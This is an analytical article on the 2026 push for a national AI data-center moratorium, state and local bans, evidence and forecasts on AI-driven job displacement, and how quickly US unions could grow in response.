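Better reporting of AI layoffs would help with this. Ocasio-Cortez said AI was "responsible for over 54,000 layoffs" in 2025, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The number matches a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which relies on the reasons employers give. Those reasons can be unreliable, as Amazon's shifting explanations for its office layoffs show. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report jobs they cut or left unfilled because of AI. Counting unfilled jobs would capture avoided hiring like Amazon's, though the reports would not save jobs by themselves.

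Other proposals apply to particular uses of AI. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO wants state laws against using AI to monitor workers or to make health care decisions without human oversight. The Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck. That would save driving jobs more directly than a moratorium, but it would eliminate most of the savings from the vehicles. Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, replies that trucking is dangerous and bad for drivers' health. If the trucks prove safer without a driver, the Teamsters' rule would be harder to defend on safety grounds, though drivers would still need other work.

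### States and voters act first

State and local governments moved faster than Congress. When Sanders announced the bill in March, his office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums. By December about 700 cities and counties had bans or pauses, and five states had suspended approvals, according to Labor Notes.

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. In July, New York became the first state to impose one, for up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch explains in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) that the moratorium applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts. It therefore exempts some sites that the Sanders bill would stop. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had championed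 data centers, halted approvals in August and later said the companies had "dug their own grave".

On 3 November, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans and 12 partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Labor Notes reports 45 of 46, so it seems to have counted more measures.

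Jobs were not the main issue in these votes. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution. New York's order likewise gives officials time to study the power grid, water and air, not AI's effects on workers. A state could therefore lift its moratorium once developers agreed to pay for power lines, without doing anything about job displacement.

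Developers have begun to offer communities more. One company promised $110 million for schools and amenities near a proposed site in Maryland, but local politicians still put the project on hold. Labor Notes reports that a few senior construction-union officers have started to compromise as well. They have reason to, because their members get no work from a project that residents block.

The bill has hardly moved in Congress. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). One of them, André Carson of Indiana, acknowledged the unions' dilemma, saying data centers could create good union jobs but also eliminate jobs, according to his office's *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026). LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium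 Act* (2026) lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and shows both versions still in committee.

The elections gave the sponsors new hope. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill's passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Hawley had called for a moratorium a few days earlier and urged Republicans to act before they lost the Senate, as Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported. Other senators who favor local or state pauses, such as Republican Roger Marshall of Kansas and Democrat Raphael Warnock of Georgia, do not necessarily support a national one.

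The current bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers. Trump did say he would have signed a recent bill to make technology companies pay for the power generation their data centers require, but it was blocked in the Senate. Such a law has a better chance than a national halt, but it would protect households from higher electricity costs, not protect jobs.

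## How fast AI is displacing workers and how fast unions can grow

*Rolling Stone* asked whether the working class can organize before AI crushes it. The answer depends on how fast AI displaces workers and how fast unions grow. Congress is unlikely to slow AI or strengthen unions before 2029, so for now both speeds depend mostly on what employers and workers do under existing law.

### Jobs and pay in late 2026

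The American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of over 90,000, as Carbonaro (2026) reported in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. Yet unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Weak job growth is poor evidence that AI is displacing workers, because the population is aging and immigration has slowed, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

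Layoffs are rare. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of payrolls, and hired 5.4 million. In early November, new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest four-week average on record.

The figures on pay are worse. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent over the year to November while prices rose nearly 4 percent, so the average worker could buy slightly less. Employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Labor's share of business output, a different measure used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In an economy of more than $30 trillion,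 one percentage point of national income is over $300 billion, or about $2,000 for each wage and salary worker.

These figures support Sanders's complaint about who gets the gains better than they support warnings of mass unemployment. But AI cannot be the main cause of the fall in labor's share, which has been going on for decades and which GDN Online attributes partly to weaker unions and the movement of well-paid factory work abroad. Productivity growth also hasn't sped up, as it should have if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale while output kept growing. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, close to its average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019.

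### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI is displacing workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from January 2021 to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compares how employment changed for workers of different ages.

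The study found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample has grown by about 6 percent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

Suppose a company had 100 workers of that age in November 2022, with 57 of them in the two most exposed groups, as in the sample. By June 2026 it would have about 51 young workers in exposed jobs and 47 in other jobs. If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10 percent, there would be 63 of them, so 12 are missing, or 19 percent. Workers this young make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs are only about 1 percent of all jobs, a loss that is easy to overlook in national totals.

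Companies created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them.

How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on whether people ask Claude to do a task or to help them with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. In occupations where they mostly use it for help, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

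The study does not prove that AI is the cause. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for interest rates and remote work. It falls to 9 points when they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. With all the adjustments together, it is 8 points, which could be due to chance.

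One reading is that employers want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Another is that graduates do much of the work AI is good at, so adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap between the two kinds of occupation had also widened before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But it has kept widening, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

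In the Fox News op-ed, Sanders wrote that employment had already fallen by 16 percent for younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The figure comes from the November 2025 version of the study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which measured the decline relative to less exposed workers and adjusted for changes at each firm. The number of young people in exposed jobs had fallen by less than 16 percent.

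### Why other studies find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in the federal household survey and did not find it. Recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

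Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed.

These results and the payroll study can both be correct. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is missing from the exposed jobs in ADP's records, yet the household survey counts that person as employed. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never had one does not appear in any exposure group. Its sample is also much smaller than ADP's, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out, which makes it hard to study a narrow age group within a set of occupations.

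ADP's records are detailed, but the study covers only full-time workers at firms that existed throughout the period, most of them fairly large. If young programmers moved from big companies to startups, their jobs would appear in the data as lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a smaller gap in national surveys than in their own sample, so 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole.

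Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University examined whether the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's launch. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk would employ fewer people. Their Brookings article *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports a broadly stable labor market after 33 months. This is good evidence against large losses up to August 2025, but the method would be slow to detect the effect of, for example, an accounting firm keeping all its experienced staff and no longer hiring beginners.

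### How many jobs AI has cost so far

The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated in November that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They also name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Slower workforce growth would create a similar gap even without AI, so 1.5 million is closer to an upper limit on AI's effect than to an estimate of it.

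Counting only the layoffs that companies attribute to AI gives a lower figure. Goldman Sachs put these at 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, equal to 0.3 percent of September's 1.6 million layoffs. The count excludes jobs that companies left unfilled and includes some layoffs for which AI was an excuse.

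AI has probably reduced the number of American jobs by between 200,000 and 1.5 million, or 0.1 to 1 percent of wage and salary employment. The range is wide because employers leave few records when they avoid hiring.

### How Sanders's staff got to 100 million

Sanders's staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. The staff gave ChatGPT the federal job descriptions, and the projected losses included 89 percent of fast-food and counter jobs, 64 percent of accounting jobs, 47 percent of truck driving jobs and 40 percent of registered nursing jobs, according to the Senate HELP Committee.

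A job description lists tasks but does not show what a machine would cost, whether customers would accept it, or what an employer would do with the time saved. If AI took over 40 percent of a nurse's tasks, a hospital could employ 40 percent fewer nurses, or keep them all and give patients more attention. The estimate counts only the job losses and does not subtract new jobs elsewhere. It also relies on a chatbot's guesses, with no check against what happened to occupations that have already automated similar tasks.

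The staff report says that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and describes its result as one possible future in which corporations push automation aggressively. Losing nearly 100 million jobs in a decade would average about 10 million a year. In the year to November 2026, the number of unemployed Americans fell by 900,000. The losses could still come later, but they would have to exceed 10 million a year to reach that total within the decade.

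### Forecasts of what comes next

Lichtenberg and Sanders cite other forecasts, which differ on both scale and timing.

| Who made the forecast | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI fully automates most white-collar work | 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear and unemployment reaches 10 to 20 percent | 2026 to 2030 |
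| McKinsey Global Institute | 6 to 16 million workers may need to change occupation | By 2035 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI displaces up to 9 percent of workers, or about 13 million | Mostly after 2027 |

Amodei's forecast would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed people, compared with 6.9 million now. He made it in May 2025, so the early end of its time range has passed without that rise. By May 2026 he was also stressing that when machines do most of a job, people can concentrate on the part that remains. McKinsey's forecast is much milder than it looks beside the others, because it is about people changing occupations, who need not be out of work for long.

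Researchers disagree just as widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about fully automating every occupation, they put the date at 2116. In a survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The answers depend heavily on the wording and can move by decades in a year, so they are of little use to a worker choosing a career.

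Past job data cannot settle how fast AI is displacing workers, because AI is improving faster than employers can reorganize work around it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software engineering test on which AI's score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, and models have improved much more since. Payroll records that end in June 2026 partly reflect hiring plans that companies made when AI could do much less.

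Skeptics answer that AI's ability is not the main limit on how fast it displaces workers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects the core tasks of jobs to shrink while the checking and supervision around them grow. The political writer Richard Hanania suggests that managers might keep employees whom AI could replace for several reasons, including that they like having people to boss around and don't want to feel bad about cutting jobs. Most of these reasons protect people who already have jobs. A manager feels much less guilt about not hiring an applicant he never met, which fits the pattern in the payroll data.

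Goldman's economists think the timing of displacement will depend on when a recession comes. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. If AI follows the same pattern, slow displacement between recessions does not prove that it will stay slow.

Goldman does not expect a recession in 2027, and the forecasts Carbonaro collected put unemployment that year between 4.1 and 4.5 percent. Workers may therefore have some time, but not much compared with how long it takes to unionize under American labor law. A group that began organizing in January 2027, won an election six months later and then took the average 431 days to reach a first contract would have one in September 2028.

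### How many workers join unions each year

No agency publishes a complete count of new union members. In 2023 and 2024, which were good years for organizing, unions won NLRB elections covering roughly 100,000 workers a year. Unions also gain workers through voluntary recognition and public-employee elections, but employers do not have to report every recognition agreement. Some of the 100,000 never become members because their employer never agrees to a contract or they decline to join. Election filings were falling in 2026.

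The United States has 147 million wage and salary workers, so one percentage point of union density is about 1.5 million people. The table shows how long unions would need to reach three levels of density if the workforce stayed the same size and unions lost no members. Doubling membership, which is Sanders's goal, would raise density to roughly 20 percent. Jody Calemine of the AFL-CIO talked about the 30 percent level in Congress.

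| Density | New members needed | At 100,000 a year | At 500,000 a year | At 1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 percent | 1.5 million | 15 years | 3 years | 18 months |
| 20 percent | 14.7 million | 147 years | 29 years | 15 years |
| 30 percent | 29.4 million | 294 years | 59 years | 29 years |

Even the figures in the first column are optimistic, because the workforce grows. Forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed expect about 62,800 new jobs a month in 2027, or 754,000 in the year. To keep density at 10 percent, unions need about 75,000 new members from that growth. Some will join automatically, for example when a unionized hospital hires a nurse. If all 75,000 had to come from new organizing, only 25,000 of the 100,000 would be left to raise density, and a one-percentage-point increase would take 60 years.

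Hiring and layoffs at unionized workplaces can easily change the number of workers unions represent more than a year's union elections do. In 2025 that number rose by 463,000, several times what elections could have added. Survey error may account for part of the increase.

Density can also rise because nonunion jobs disappear. If AI eliminated 10 million nonunion jobs and no union jobs, density would go from 10.0 to 10.7 percent. Unions would look stronger in the statistics, but they would have no more members, and more unemployed people would be competing for work.

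### What was different in the 1930s and 1940s

Unions have grown much faster than this before. Union density rose from 6.9 percent in 1933 to 35 percent by the end of the Second World War, according to *Innovations in Collective Action in the Labor Movement* (Nahmias, 2021). The two figures come from different sources and may not measure the workforce in the same way, but they imply a rise of roughly 2.3 percentage points a year. The same rise in today's workforce would mean about 3.4 million new members a year, 34 times as many as elections have recently brought in.

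Hardly anyone predicted the greatest expansion of American unions. In 1932, shortly before it began, George Barnett, the president of the American Economic Association, attributed the decline of unions mainly to "occupational changes and to technological revolutions". Barnett's mistake is a good reason not to treat the table above as a forecast, but unions in the 1930s had several advantages that they lack now.

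In the 1930s and 1940s, the federal government helped unions in ways it does not today. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave workers a legal route to recognition, although Nahmias notes that the act was as much a product of growing union strength as a cause of it. During the Second World War, the government needed factories to keep running without strikes, so its War Labor Board often made employers accept contracts that required union members to remain in the union.

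Workers in the 1930s were also easier to organize in large numbers. After autoworkers occupied General Motors plants in the winter of 1936–37, their union grew from about 30,000 members to several hundred thousand within a year. Starbucks baristas have had to win nearly 700 separate elections to reach 12,000 members. Unions also can no longer rely on some of their old tactics. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers could fire workers who occupied a plant, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 banned most strikes and boycotts aimed at companies other than the workers' own employer.

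Other conditions for union growth are at least as good as they were in the 1930s. Gallup found 72 percent approval of unions in 1936, almost the same as now, and about half of nonunion workers say they would vote for one. Unemployment is far lower, which should make workers less afraid of being fired. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that tight job markets let workers demand better pay and conditions, and wants the government to create jobs in care, education and public services. But employers are hiring so few people that low unemployment may reassure workers less than it used to, and wages are still rising more slowly than prices.

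Growth is therefore very unlikely to return to 2.3 points a year before 2029. Even a few tenths of a point a year would be a sharp break with recent decades.

### Where AI exposure is high and unions are weak

Faster growth would help only if it reached the workers AI affects, and unions are now weakest among them. In the payroll study, the missing jobs are among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations such as software development and customer service. Few workers that young belong to a union, and hardly anyone in finance or professional services does. Carbonaro reports that insurance employment has fallen for 13 months in a row. If 1.5 million baristas, nurses and delivery drivers joined unions, union density would reach 11 percent, but software developers would be no better protected.

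Government is the main exception. Almost a third of public employees belong to unions, and many of them teach or do office work such as processing claims. Their unions could bargain over AI on a large scale, but the Trump administration has ended collective bargaining for about one million federal workers, according to the Senate HELP Committee.

Unions also face a problem when employers avoid hiring, because someone a bank never hired cannot sign an authorization card there or vote in a union election. A union answers to its current members, who may be content to let the employer stop hiring if their own jobs are safe.

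### Whether more union members would change the outcome

In American coal mining, a strong union won its members a share of the gains from mechanization, but most of their jobs still disappeared. The United Mine Workers represented most of the country's soft-coal miners. In 1950 its president, John L. Lewis, accepted mechanization in return for higher wages and a payment on every ton of coal to fund health care and pensions. Over the next ten years, employment in the industry fell from about 416,000 to 169,000. Output fell by only about a fifth, as customers switched to oil and gas, so roughly two thirds of the job losses came from higher output per miner.

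Research on industrial robots suggests that unions can do more for people who already have jobs. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that in American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of adults with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4 percent.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) found that robots caused no loss of total employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014. German factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in new occupations. Factories did lose jobs, but only because they hired fewer young people. Strong unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside German companies, are a likely reason employers retrained workers instead of dismissing them. Germany also had booming exports and a good apprenticeship system, so the comparison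 can't isolate the effect of unions and works councils. Labor's share of income still fell in the regions with the most robots.

The German pattern looks a lot like what the payroll data now show in America, where most employers have no union. Higher union density alone would therefore probably not help young people looking for a first job. Higher density could matter more in a recession, when employers start laying off experienced workers too.

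Unions can also give employers a reason to automate. Nahmias cites research finding that union membership raises wages by 15 to 20 percent. In the earlier factory example, suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $1,100 a week. An owner who pays $1,000 a week would keep the worker, but one who pays a union wage of $1,150 would save $50 a week by buying the robot. A union can prevent this with staffing rules, as the dockworkers did, or accept fewer jobs at better pay, as the miners did.

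Doubling union density to 20 percent would be a historic achievement, but by a rough estimate it would directly reverse the fall in labor's share of national income by about one percentage point at most. If the new members got the same wage gain of 15 to 20 percent, total pay would rise by 1.5 to 2 percent. Even if all of that came out of profits and nobody lost a job, employee compensation would go from 49.6 percent of national income to between 50.3 and 50.6 percent. Nonunion employers might raise wages too, as Delta does, which would add to the effect.

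American law also limits what a larger union movement could bargain over. Nahmias contrasts American unions, which generally cannot bargain over how a company is managed, with European ones that have a formal role in such decisions. Sanders's staff want workers at large companies to elect at least 45 percent of the board, partly to give them a say in how their employer uses AI.

Germany has required some companies to give workers a third of their board seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared these companies with slightly younger ones that did not have to. The seats did not raise wages, but companies that had them invested more in equipment. They also outsourced less of their work, which would have helped the 12 nurses at Montefiore. These findings are weak support for the idea that board seats would give workers a larger share of AI's gains.

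Rules on hiring would address the losses in the payroll data more directly. Construction unions already negotiate over how many apprentices work alongside experienced members. A similar clause for office work might require one trainee for every ten accountants, so that an employer could not use AI to stop recruiting altogether. The trainees would cost the employer money, so a nonunion competitor could charge less. Such a clause would also have to start in workplaces that already have a union, so it would probably reach government offices long before banks or software companies.
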